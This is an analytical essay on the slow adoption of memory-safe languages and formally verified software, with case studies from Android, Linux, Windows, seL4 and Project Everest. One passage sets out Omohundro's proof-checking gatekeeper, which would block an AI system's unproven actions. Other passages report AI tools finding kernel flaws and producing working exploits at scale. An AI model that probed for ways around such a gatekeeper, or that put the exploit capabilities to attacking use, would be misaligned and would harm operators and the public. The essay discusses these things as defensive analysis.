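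Shared libraries are attractive because one decision can change many products. According to Bradley and Sastry, when researchers found buffer overflows in dnsmasq in 2017, this small network program came with most versions of Linux, Android, and the firmware of many home routers. It had one primary maintainer, so only one person had to agree to a replacement.

An invented example shows the effect of that decision. A library is used in 200 products, and its maintainers take a year to review and accept a verified replacement. The replacement has the same functions as the old library, so all 200 vendors can rebuild their products immediately, and nobody has to write 200 specifications or persuade 200 teams of maintainers. Suppose 40 percent of devices update themselves as soon as a vendor ships the new version, and engineers have to visit the rest, reaching a tenth of that group each year. Two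 years after the replacement became available, 46 percent of devices run it, and after four years 58 percent do. If every device needs a visit, the figures are 10 percent and 30 percent.

Choosing a shared library greatly speeds up production and acceptance, but it doesn't help a device that can't be updated until a technician visits. Sharing also carries a risk, because if the specification omits something important, every product that uses the library inherits the mistake.

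Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* reports that the company's engineers proved a property of the deserializer, the code that unpacks incoming data, in Android's Binder driver. The driver runs on three billion devices and handles data that attackers can control. A single proof could hardly reach more devices, though this one covers only one part of one driver.

Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that protects dangerous equipment without replacing the software around it. The gatekeeper is a small checker between a complicated system, such as an AI, and the machine that carries out its instructions. The system has to supply a proof that each proposed action meets a written specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks any action that lacks a valid one. In his example, a DNA synthesizer would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A water company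 could keep its old, flawed controller and add a simpler gatekeeper that blocks any command that would raise the pressure above a safe limit.

A gatekeeper that checks the controller's commands to the valves could shorten the production stage a great deal, because engineers would specify a few forbidden outcomes rather than the controller's full behavior. But an intruder who took over the old controller could still cut off the water if closing the valves is a permitted command. The gatekeeper must also sit on the only route to the valves, so someone has to install hardware at every station. Tegmark and Omohundro want such hardware to detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. They note that an attacker could trigger this defense to disable a machine.

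Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, a plan for the Atlantic Council think tank, prioritize operators rather than components. They would start with "Section 9" companies, the US government's category for those where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. They want formal methods used on both the office systems and the operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) at these companies, with memory-safe languages as a first step where money or staff are short. A task force of government and industry experts would help write the code.

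Kramer and colleagues argue that regulation is necessary, as it was for safer cars and clean air, because companies often give cybersecurity too little priority by themselves. They also say the existing federal road map for memory-safe languages lacks urgency. Starting with these companies puts protection where an attack would hurt other people most and reduces the number of organizations that regulators have to persuade, but it doesn't make any one company move faster. A large grid operator may own the same old controllers as a small one, and shutting them down may cost it more.

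### The weakest link

The usual objection to partial adoption is that attackers will move to whatever remains unprotected. Tegmark and Omohundro quote a lock-picking expert who says, "Security is only as good as its weakest link". Bradley and Sastry expect this to happen if their own plan succeeds. They note that many attacks already rely on social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or access), which translating code into Rust does not prevent.

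Suppose a network has n openings, and an attacker who tries one of them succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten openings and a 30 percent chance at each, the attacker gets in 97 percent of the time. Removing all memory errors would close about seven of the ten if the 70 percent figure applied to this network, and the attacker would still get in 66 percent of the time. Most of the benefit comes from closing the last few openings. AI also raises the attacker's chance at each opening. If better tools doubled it to 60 percent, the attacker would get in through the remaining three 94 percent of the time, which would erase nearly all the benefit of closing the other seven.

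The main argument for partial adoption is that closing some openings still makes attacks more expensive. An attacker who has to find another way in spends more time and money, and may choose a different target. How much more the attacker spends depends on the next cheapest way in. If a memory error costs $50,000 to exploit and a stolen password costs $60,000 to obtain, removing the memory error raises the price of the attack by a fifth. If the next option costs $500,000, the price rises tenfold. The argument is strongest for mass attacks, because an attacker can use one flaw in a common library against a million devices but has to trick the staff of each utility separately. AI could make tricking staff cheaper, which would weaken the argument.

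A better answer is to make the attacker get through several barriers in a row. Kramer and colleagues recommend dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't reach the others, and they blame missing segmentation for breaches at 22 Danish energy operators. If the network in the example has three segments and the attacker must break into each in turn, the chance of getting through all three is P³. That is 92 percent with ten openings in each segment and 28 percent with three openings in each. Partial adoption therefore cuts the attacker's chances by more than two-thirds, compared with a third when there is only one segment. This assumes that the segments fail independently, which they won't if all three rely on the same flawed firewall.

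Segmentation also takes years to adopt, so a plan that relies on it to make up for slow installation faces a second delay. Segmentation is one part of zero trust, an approach in which a network continually checks every user and device, regardless of where they connect. Kramer and colleagues report that even the US Department of Defense, with its money and expertise, hasn't finished adopting zero trust. Its target for office systems is 2027, and recent statements suggest an initial target of 2030 for some operational technology, with the rest several years later.

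Verified components also leave gaps where they meet. De Moura argues that components proved to satisfy a shared specification will work together correctly. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes today's verified projects as "islands of trust". Researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, so a proof about a library based on one description often can't be combined with a proof about an operating system based on another. Galois thinks AI can help build the common foundations. Until those exist, an attacker can look for flaws between two components that are each correct according to their own proofs.

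### Five points in dispute

The people who expect cheap labor to shorten the delay, the people who would protect a short list of systems first, and the pessimists disagree about five things.

1. They read the record of past adoption differently. Pessimists treat decades of slow adoption as a forecast, while those who stress labor treat it as evidence of what specialists used to cost. Those who favor a short list care more about how quickly the riskiest code improved, and can point to Android, where memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of vulnerabilities in six years.

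2. They disagree about which tasks AI takes over. Nearly everybody expects it to write code and proofs. De Moura thinks cheap proofs will also shorten certification, and the author of the cyber resilience essay thinks AI can help with specifications but that people still have to know what they want. If AI takes over only the writing, most of the five stages of delay remain.

3. Installation may depend mainly on labor or mainly on downtime and caution. The labor argument needs the first to be true. Partial adoption can survive the second, but only if the important components sit in devices that update themselves or in a small number of places that engineers can visit quickly.

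4. Rules might make operators move faster, or add another queue. Kramer and colleagues want regulation, and Bradley and Sastry want federal purchasing rules that favor memory-safe software. Both proposals assume that governments can write and enforce the rules in time, and that regulators won't slow the replacements down with the same certification process that they apply to everything else.

5. The date of the threat decides how much speed is enough. Bradley and Sastry allow three to five years for their whole program, from choosing the libraries to helping maintainers and major users switch. Galois thinks AI has already made exploits cheaper and faster to produce. If Galois is right, saving labor can no longer secure a head start for most systems, though it can still shorten the time for which they remain exposed.

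## How long the move to memory-safe languages has taken

Programmers have had memory-safe languages since Lisp appeared around 1960, and Java brought them into ordinary business software in 1995. Neither language displaced C from operating systems, drivers or industrial controllers. Java and most of its relatives rely on a garbage collector, a routine that looks for memory the program no longer needs and may stall the program while doing so. Jacobs describes such stalls as unacceptable in a phone's modem, which has to answer the network in real time (*Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*). A relay that must open a circuit breaker within milliseconds has the same problem.

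Rust removed that obstacle because its compiler does most of the checking before the program runs. Version 1.0 came out in May 2015, so 2015 is the fairest starting point for measuring adoption lag in low-level software. For most of the more than sixty years since Lisp appeared, programmers had no practical safe language for this kind of work, so counting from Lisp would overstate the lag.

| Year | What happened |
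|---|---|
| 2015 | Rust 1.0 comes out |
| 2019 | Android's developers start to favor memory-safe languages for new code |
| 2021 | Google announces Rust support for Android |
| 2022 | The Linux kernel accepts its first Rust code |
| 2025 | Google's Android developers add slightly more Rust than C++; Ubuntu makes Rust versions of basic commands its default |
| 2026 | Microsoft gives Rust the same internal rank as C++ |

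Several of these dates mark only when an organization first allowed its programmers to use Rust. Google took six years to allow it, the Linux project seven and Microsoft eleven.

### Android's memory errors since 2019

Android, Google's phone operating system, has the best public record of the move to memory-safe languages. It had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025). Around that time, the Android team began writing more new code in these languages, years before the US government started asking vendors for memory-safety roadmaps.

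| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | | below 20% |

The 2022 count of memory errors comes from 21CTO's *How Rust is Making Android Safer*. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* reports that 2022 was the first year in which memory errors were a minority of Android's flaws. The count rose slightly in 2023, when researchers reported unusually many flaws of every kind, but the share kept falling. Google (2024) projected the 2024 count from the 27 flaws recorded by September. The latest share comes from Vander Stoep (2025), *Rust in Android*.

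Google got these results without rewriting Android. Its developers write new features in Rust, Java or Kotlin and mostly change the old C and C++ code only to fix bugs. Google therefore focuses on making it safe for Rust and C++ to call each other, so that new components can work alongside old ones.

Rust probably contributed less to the early decline than the headline figures suggest. About three-quarters of the fall from 223 to 36 had happened by 2022, and Vander Stoep's chart of Google's own additions to Android shows very little Rust before 2023. Java, Kotlin, a slowdown in new unsafe code and better defenses for existing C++ must account for much of the early progress, so a company that only adopts Rust shouldn't expect the same decline.

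The migration also seems to have saved Google's developers time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes and need about 20 percent fewer revisions. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but teams choose which components to write in Rust and may choose the easier ones. If the savings are real, the free-rider problem largely disappears for new code, because the developer benefits even if no attack ever comes. Operators who replace working controllers don't get these savings.

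### Why Google leaves old code alone

Google's policy depends on the claim that flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. If developers stop adding new flaws, the old ones should decline like a radioactive substance. With an average flaw lifetime of L years, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/L),

and the half-life is L × ln 2, or about 0.69 L.

Google's simulation sets L, the average lifetime of a flaw, at 2.5 years, which gives a half-life of 1.7 years. After five years, e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of the flaws remain, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google also cites a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which found longer lifetimes. By those figures, new code has only 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, which implies an average lifetime of about 4.1 years and a half-life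 of 2.8 years.

| Years without new flaws | Flaws left, half-life 1.7 years | Flaws left, half-life 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 61% |
| 4 | 20% | 38% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% |

The simulated code base doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. The amount of unsafe code keeps growing, but memory errors drop sharply by the final year because most of the unsafe code is old by then, and old code has the fewest flaws per line. Google therefore thinks that rewriting old code is usually a poor use of programmers' time.

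Android has done slightly better than this. The number of flaws fell from 223 to 36 in five years, which implies a half-life of about 1.9 years. That is close to the rate for a product that takes in no new unsafe code, even though Google's developers were still writing plenty of C++. Google suggests that its parallel work on hardening the old code may explain the difference.

But a flaw disappears only when somebody finds it, fixes it and ships the fix. The 1.7-year half-life describes a product that thousands of researchers examine, some of them for money, and whose maker responds. Few people have ever looked at the firmware of a twenty-year-old pump controller, and the vendor may have stopped issuing updates, so nearly all its original flaws may remain. It would be a mistake for an operator to apply Google's conclusion to that controller and leave it alone because it is old.

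### What happens when AI searches the old code

In October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel with an unreleased security model. The system flagged 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724, according to NewsBreak's *Prototype Finds Linux Kernel Flaws at Scale*. It then produced 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit, and notes that the Pwn2Own hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one. During the ten-day search, other contributors patched more than 100 further flaws of the same kind.

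If AI lets defenders find flaws five times faster, the flaws' half-life drops from 1.7 years to about four months, and only 2 percent remain after two years. That would strengthen Google's case, but because attackers can run the same search, it would mainly help products that update quickly, as with Mozilla's Firefox fixes.

A deeper problem with the decay estimate is that it comes only from flaws that people eventually found. Suppose a product has 500 memory errors, of which human researchers could find 100 and would always miss 400. After five years at Google's rate, they would have removed 86 of the 100 and would be reporting few new flaws, but 414 errors would remain. If AI can find the 400 that people miss, the code was never as safe as the decline in reports suggested.

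Some old flaws have surfaced. A researcher at Anthropic reported an error in how Linux sets up network connections, present since version 4.4 in early 2016. An attacker can trigger it remotely without logging in, and Hackaday reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a working exploit for one common configuration. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, has described a Bluetooth bug that was 15 years old. Both cases are consistent with the decay curve, because a few of the thousands of flaws in the kernel should last that long.

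The ages of the 1,724 flaws that OpenAI reproduced would be a much better test of Google's policy of leaving old code alone. If most are in code from the last five years, the policy still makes sense, though with a shorter half-life for flaws. If they are spread evenly through the old code, the policy looks unwise and large-scale rewriting becomes more attractive.

Recent patch totals can't settle this. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more flaws fixed in one month than the 2024 figures imply for all of that year, but its total may cover more components and doesn't separate memory errors from other flaws. Dixon's *What Is AI-Assisted Vulnerability Research?* reports that Chrome 158 fixed 204 security issues in the same month, several of which Claude helped find.

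### New code, all code and flaws

Claims about migration often mix up three measures: the share of a company's new code that is memory-safe, the share of all its code that is memory-safe, and the share of its security flaws that are memory errors. These can differ widely. Suppose a company with 10 million lines of C++ starts writing all its new code in Rust, at a million lines a year. After five years, 100 percent of its new code is memory-safe, but only a third of all its code is. If its flaws decay at Google's rate, its memory errors will have fallen by 86 percent.

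Android shows the same spread:

- In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deletions. This comparison leaves out Java, Kotlin and code from other companies.
- Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. An undated page from the Android Open Source Project puts code in C, C++ and assembly at over 70 percent of the platform.
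- Memory errors made up less than 20 percent of flaws in 2025.

A vendor can choose the most flattering figure. Buyers should be especially careful with memory errors' share of all flaws, because it also depends on how many other flaws researchers find. Android's published figures imply about 70 other flaws in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If that number had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34 percent of the 2024 total rather than 24. The share can also rise while Android is becoming safer, for example if an AI search finds hundreds of old C++ memory errors.

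None of these figures measures coverage, because they describe source code at Google and not the phones in use.

The best-known count for software outside the big companies comes from CISA and the FBI, which published an analysis of 172 critical open-source projects in June 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than half were written in memory-unsafe languages. The figure is a count of projects, so a small utility counts as much as an operating system. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show how fast that share is changing.

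### Linux, Windows and Ubuntu

Linux accepted its first Rust code in 2022, and in December 2025 its maintainers agreed to stop treating the language as an experiment. In late 2025, Vander Stoep described Android's 6.12 kernel as Google's first with Rust support and its first with a Rust driver in production. It took about three years to get from the first merge to a single production driver in one company's phones.

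Kroah-Hartman strongly supports Rust. According to an account reposted by SoylentNews, he said at the 2026 Rust Week conference that the kernel team was publishing about 13 vulnerabilities a day after a surge in bugs found by AI. He estimated that Rust's compile-time checks would prevent 60 percent of the kernel's bugs, including forgotten locks and unchecked errors as well as memory errors. But he also said "we don't want rewrites" and advised leaving existing C alone unless the person rewriting a file also maintains it. The kernel is so large that reserving Rust mainly for new work will leave most of the code in C for a very long time.

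One of the first Rust components in the Linux kernel, which draws a QR code on the screen after a crash, had a memory bug. The kernel passed it a buffer and the buffer's size, but the component never checked the size. Kroah-Hartman used this bug to argue that Rust is not a cure-all.

Microsoft's migration is harder to measure. The French trade-press article *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan* reports that in September 2026 the company gave Rust the same status as C++, C# and TypeScript, and that more than 100 of its code repositories already used a new Rust compiler back end. Microsoft is rewriting parts of the Windows kernel, graphics drivers and system services in Rust, but it does not plan to replace decades of C and C++ code all at once. The official change in status came four years after Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business,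 called for an end to new projects in C and C++ in 2022.

In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, advertised a job on his team and said his goal was to eliminate every line of C and C++ at the company by 2030. He then clarified that this was a research project on tools for translating code, and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. The 2030 date is not company policy, though some people still quote it as such.

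In October 2025 Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, made Rust versions of the basic file and text commands its default, replacing old C programs that worked. Six months later, Ubuntu 26.04, a long-term release of the kind that cautious organizations install, still used the C versions of cp, mv and rm, which copy, move and delete files. The Rust consultancy corrode attributes this to an audit that found a cluster of race conditions in the Rust versions. A program checks that a file path is safe and then acts on it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker who can write to the parent folder can replace part of the path with a link to another file, and the program then performs its privileged action on that file. Rust's rules don't prevent this, and its standard library makes the mistake easy.

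This is good evidence for Google's policy. The C commands have had decades of scrutiny for this kind of mistake, and a rewrite loses the benefit of that work unless somebody carries the lessons over. A faithful AI translation might keep the old precautions, but the type system would not detect a missing one.

### The flaws in Rust's own library

On November 9, 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab published *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026), which reports that the lab's AI scanning system found several memory errors in the library that comes with Rust. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behavior, where the language guarantees nothing and memory corruption becomes possible.

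This can happen because the library does much of its work in unsafe code, the marked passages where Rust relaxes its rules. Bae sorts the errors into three patterns of misplaced trust:

1. Some unsafe code trusts other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. For instance, a routine might briefly leave two variables owning the same piece of memory while it calls a function that the user supplied. If that function panics, the cleanup may free the memory twice.
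2. Some trusts an implementation that the user supplied to be correct. If a user's list type reports ten items and then produces twelve, a routine that set aside room for ten may write past the end.
3. Some trusts the underlying system. An operating system that reported reading more bytes than the buffer could hold might cause a similar overflow.

Georgia Tech reported that Rudra, a tool Bae had earlier built with colleagues there, scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory errors, two of them in the standard library. Bae, Kim and colleagues warned in *RUDRA* (2021) that one bug in any unsafe code breaks Rust's memory-safety guarantee for the whole program. Cook et al., who describe an effort to prove the standard library free of undefined behavior, count about 34,000 functions in it. Roughly 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe to call but use unsafe code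 inside.

*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a flaw in the Rust compiler, reported in October 2026, that lets safe code read memory after the program has freed it. The Rust project thinks exploiting it requires deliberately hostile source code.

Safe Rust rules out memory errors only if the compiler, the standard library and any unsafe code the program relies on are correct. In most cases this limitation matters little, because an attacker usually controls a program's input but not its source code, and many of these bugs occur only if the program calls the library in an odd way. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, adds that Rust and C/C++ programmers treat potential memory flaws differently, so counts of published vulnerabilities aren't directly comparable. Rust programmers regard a library as faulty if any safe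 use of it could corrupt memory, even if no real program uses it that way, whereas C programmers would usually blame the caller.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with one potential flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust. Google caught the Rust flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library, before release. One flaw is a tiny sample, and the Rust code is younger and may have had less scrutiny. But if AI tools found fifty more, the density would still be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the figure for C and C++.

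Repairs are the bigger problem. Rust normally copies the parts of the standard library that a program needs into the finished program, so a corrected library protects a device only after the vendor rebuilds the program and the operator installs it. Java had a similar problem that same month. Hackaday describes Java4Shell, a buffer overflow in the Java runtime's routine for decoding Base64, a common text encoding. A malformed final chunk of input made the routine write 64 bytes where it should have written at most two, and the security firm Calif used this to take control of the machine remotely. The flaw affects only fairly recent versions of the runtime, as Google's argument about new code would predict. But tools that check a program's libraries for known flaws don't detect it, and operators have to replace the runtime everywhere it is installed.

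### The lag for Google and for everyone else

Google is close to the best case for a company that controls its whole product. It writes most of Android, decides what language its programmers use, and can ship fixes every month. Android's memory errors fell by 62 percent in the three years after Google changed its policy in 2019, and by about 84 percent in five. At the pace of the first three years, a company that began on the first day of a two-year head start would still have a little over half of its memory errors at the end, and about 28 percent after four years. It would do better if AI sped up the search for old flaws and its customers installed the fixes quickly.

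Getting started took another four years after Rust 1.0, or six counting to official Rust support. AI could shorten that stage a great deal, because much of the time went to learning the language and building tools. But eleven years after Rust 1.0, neither Android nor Linux has moved most of its code to memory-safe languages, and neither project intends to rewrite the rest. The lag until half of either project's total code is memory-safe is already more than a decade and has no visible end, unless AI-run translations change what companies are willing to attempt.

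Google has less control over the modem in its Pixel phones, which runs tens of megabytes of mostly proprietary C and C++. Google's own researchers have shown that an attacker can take the modem over through the internet. Jacobs describes a rewrite as unrealistic in the near term, since modem suppliers have built up the code over decades and treat much of it as a trade secret. For the Pixel 10, Google added one 371-kilobyte Rust component that reads the replies when the phone looks up an internet address. Real-time deadlines and secret supplier code are also normal in industrial control equipment, so the modem may be a better guide than Android to how long the move would take in a power station.

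A fix may have to pass through several organizations before it reaches critical infrastructure. Linux developers fixed a remotely exploitable connection flaw with a four-line patch in mid-October 2026, but at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main distributors, were still working on their fixes. A utility whose controller contains Linux must then wait for the controller's manufacturer to test and release an update, and for a chance to install it. Replacing a program with a memory-safe one takes longer. Judging by the record, a determined vendor probably needs three to five years to cut its memory errors substantially, and its customers benefit only when they next update or replace their equipment.

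## How long formally verified software has taken to reach use

Some proved software has spread even more slowly than Rust, as one would expect given that a full proof takes far more work than a switch to Rust. seL4 first flew on a test helicopter about six years after its proof, and the CompCert compiler took roughly a decade to reach its first known use in a nuclear plant. Other proved software reached use quickly. Firefox shipped proved encryption code a year after the project behind it began, and a Paris metro line opened in 1998 with the proof of its safety software already finished. The difference depended partly on how difficult the proofs were, but also on how much of the adopter's own system had to change and who paid.

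| Software | Proof finished | First use in service | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety software for Paris metro line 14 | Before opening | 1998 | Suppliers use the same method on lines in many cities |
| CompCert, a C compiler | By 2009 | By 2018 | A few nuclear and aerospace suppliers |
| seL4, a microkernel | 2009 | 2015 (test flights) | Some defense systems and one carmaker |
| Everest's encryption code | 2017 | 2017 | Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python |
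| Everest's message parsers | 2019 | 2021 | Virtual networks in Microsoft's cloud |
| Amazon's authorization engine | By 2024 | 2024 | Amazon's cloud |
| Two algorithms in Microsoft's SymCrypt | 2026 | 2026 | Preview builds of Windows |

### A kernel and a compiler

Writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years, and its proof took about 20, nearly half of which went into reusable methods and tools.

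The best-known trial of seL4 came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017. Boeing put seL4 on the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved the existing code, including Linux, into virtual machines on top of seL4 rather than rewriting it, and then moved critical parts into separate compartments. Professional attackers who were given full control of one virtual machine could crash it but couldn't get from it to the rest of the aircraft.

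This is the best precedent for protecting old equipment, because the kernel was installed underneath unverified software. The proof guaranteed only that the compartments were separate, and the software inside each one was as flawed as before.

Outside such programs seL4 has spread slowly. Its owners kept the source code closed until 2014. Since then, the main obstacle has been that a microkernel leaves out drivers, file systems and network code, so a company that wants seL4 has to find or write them and then move its own programs onto them. The Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicle operating system on seL4, but most device makers choose Linux or a commercial kernel that comes with those parts.

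CompCert replaces a single tool, which should make it much easier to adopt. It also offers a measurable gain in speed. Ordinary compilers sometimes introduce errors when they optimize a program, so makers of flight software tend to restrict optimization and accept slower code. A proved compiler lets them optimize more. Airbus cut the worst-case execution time of some of its software by 12 percent, according to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025). Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take to respond, and it limits how much work a flight computer can do.

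CompCert's first known use in a plant came late. By 2018 the German engine maker MTU had used it for the control software of emergency diesel generators at nuclear power stations. Most other programmers have little reason to switch to it, because mainstream compilers are free, usually produce faster code, and cause few failures that anyone notices, while commercial users of CompCert have to buy a license.

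### Why Everest's parts spread and the whole did not

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Much of the internet relies on OpenSSL, an implementation written in C. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let anybody read the memory of servers running OpenSSL. By then Microsoft and INRIA had a verified implementation, miTLS. They had started it around 2010, and by 2013 they had proofs for version 1.2 of the protocol.

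miTLS was never a candidate to replace OpenSSL, because it was written in F#, a language that needs a garbage collector, and was meant as a reference. It was still influential, since researchers used it to find bugs in other implementations and in the TLS standard.

Project Everest tried to turn this work into software that companies could install. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by members of the team, describes how 25 researchers and engineers signed up in 2016 for a five-year plan to produce verified drop-in replacements for the software behind secure web browsing. They picked this target partly because companies could install it piece by piece, whereas a verified operating system would have required replacing everything at once.

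The team never tackled the top layer, the web protocol itself, and didn't finish the proof of the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. Microsoft used Everest's handshake code for a while in its implementation of QUIC, a newer protocol. Microsoft went back to Schannel, the TLS library that Windows had always used, once Schannel supported the latest version of TLS. Schannel only had to catch up on features to replace the Everest code. Because the handshake proof was incomplete, Microsoft gave up less assurance than the word "verified" suggests.

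The smaller pieces did much better. Mozilla took encryption routines from Everest's HACL* library in 2017, and about 17 algorithms in Firefox's cryptographic library now come from it. Jason Donenfeld, who wrote the WireGuard network encryption software, put an Everest routine into the Linux kernel. Python's maintainers adopted a large part of HACL* after someone found a security flaw in their existing code in 2022.

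In 2018 an engineer on Project Everest noticed that its parser generator, EverParse, could protect parts of the Windows kernel that read data from outsiders. The next year the team and a Microsoft security group reviewed past vulnerabilities to choose where to start. Since 2021, EverParse code has checked the headers of every message that enters or leaves Azure's network virtualization software. Getting from the idea to full use took three years at a company that owned the tool, the product and the data center.

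### What adopters asked for

Brzuska and colleagues write that without speed, many conversations with potential users "would simply have been non-starters". Over 91 percent of secure web traffic uses an encryption method called AES-GCM, and the team's first version in pure assembly code ran 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. They eventually ported OpenSSL's own code into their verification language and verified it. The code was so intricate that one of them spent two days convinced it contained an error before finding a proof that it didn't. The verified version runs as fast as the original or faster.

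In another case, a proof let adopters use faster code that they had avoided for fear of bugs. In 2017 researchers published a faster way to compute Curve25519, a common key-agreement method, using new Intel instructions. Mozilla and WireGuard wanted it but lost interest when tests found several bugs. Everest's version used the same instructions, came with a proof, and was faster than every other implementation known at the time.

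Adopters also wanted to be able to maintain the code if the researchers disappeared, so Everest's generated C has comments and looks hand-written. If an engineer edits that C by hand, though, the proof no longer covers it. So far, nobody has needed to patch the generated C in Azure's parsers.

Many of the other requests were mundane:

- Mozilla and others wanted to copy a few files into their own source code, without depending on a whole external library.
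- Python needed the code to cope when a computer runs out of memory, which the original proofs had ignored.
- Reviewers wanted extra parentheses in arithmetic, because the generated formulas were hard to read.
- Azure's product teams would accept a loss of at most 2 percent in network throughput.
- Azure also needed a guarantee that a parser never reads the same input twice, since an attacker could change the data between the two readings.

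The team had to meet such requests in time for the adopters' deadlines, and each change to the code required a change to the proofs. The researchers had worked hard on a feature that picks the fastest routine for each processor, but nobody outside asked for it; adopters already had their own. Adopters also cared less about minimizing the trusted base than the team had expected.

Azure is also an example of how much work it takes to write a specification for old software. Many message formats were defined only by the behavior of the existing code. The team read that code, tested it against their own version, and wrote down the formats of more than a hundred kinds of message, a process they call "specification archaeology". They ended up with about 5,000 lines of specification, from which EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C. A legacy controller would need the same work, and its vendor may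 no longer employ anyone who remembers why the code behaves as it does.

### Where proof became routine

Railway signalling is the oldest success. Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for line 14 of the Paris metro, which is driverless. In this method, engineers start from an abstract specification, refine it in steps until a computer can run it, and prove each step correct. Matra generated about 86,000 lines of code and judged the proofs good enough to skip unit testing, the usual tests of each small part. Siemens, which later bought the business, and its competitor Alstom have since used the method for signalling in other cities.

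Railway standards push suppliers to use formal methods, and the main European one strongly recommends them for signalling, according to Bernardi and colleagues. But signalling projects can still fail. Transport for London cancelled a signalling contract with Bombardier after problems with the software, then hired Thales, and the price rose from £354 million to £760 million. Bernardi and colleagues think formal modelling would have exposed the flaws in the logic early.

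Amazon has used formal methods since about 2011, at first to check designs. In one case, its engineers found a flaw in the design of DynamoDB, a database service, that had survived "extensive design reviews, code reviews, and testing". Such checks cover a model of the system and don't prove that the running code is correct. Amazon later spent four years on a verified replacement for its authorization engine. It switched to the new engine in 2024 and reported that it ran three times as fast as the old one. Its engineers have since verified an implementation of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. Kostic, Becker and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* that this implementation runs 2.08 to 2.78 times faster on Amazon's Graviton processors.

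Microsoft's own product group now verifies cryptographic code, as Everest did from a research laboratory. *Rewriting SymCrypt in Rust to modernize Microsoft’s cryptographic library* (2025) announced that new algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library inside Windows and Azure, would be written in Rust and formally verified. Thirteen months later, Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) reported complete proofs for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, which computes digital fingerprints of data. Preview builds of Windows already run this code.

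Everest handed over generated C. For SymCrypt, product engineers instead write ordinary Rust, and a separate group verifies that code as written, with AI agents doing much of the proof work. A web page shows the engineers what the group has proved and what it has assumed about each function. Brzuska and colleagues concede that verifying code in a mainstream language would sometimes have been "an easier sell".

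Apple published its implementations of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, a companion method for digital signatures, in May 2026, along with their proofs. AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks* reports that the proofs cover both the portable C code and the hand-tuned assembly for Apple's chips. The proofs also caught a mistake that ordinary testing would probably have missed. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), an early version of the ML-DSA code lacked a step, so in rare cases a number could leave its permitted range and make the output wrong.

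Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all adopted verified code when the quantum threat meant that every vendor had to write and install new code anyway. There was no trusted older version of ML-KEM for a cautious engineer to prefer. These recent successes are therefore a poor guide to how quickly verified code would replace a component that has worked for twenty years and that nobody is forced to replace.

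### Who pays for the proof

In nearly all the routine cases, the company that pays for the proof also owns the code and gains from it directly. In the earlier test for replacing a component, pL > c, Amazon's own loss L is large because it runs the service that its engine protects. The proof also brought it a second gain, g, in speed and in the freedom to change the code safely, so the test becomes

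pL + g > c.

The utility in the earlier example refused to spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million. It would agree if the verified controller also saved it more than $7 million in running costs. Matra saved on unit tests, Airbus on computing time and Amazon on processing power. The saving is harder to see for pumps and valves, because a faster controller is no better if the current one already responds in time. A vendor might still save on warranty claims and emergency patches.

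Verified code can reach products that its funders don't own. Firefox, Linux and Python received Project Everest's code free because Microsoft, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon had paid for it. But those routines were small and standardized, and their spread depended on personal effort, including internships at Mozilla and repeated meetings with cryptographers. Public or philanthropic money could pay for verified versions of other shared libraries, though doing this for thousands of proprietary controllers would be much harder.

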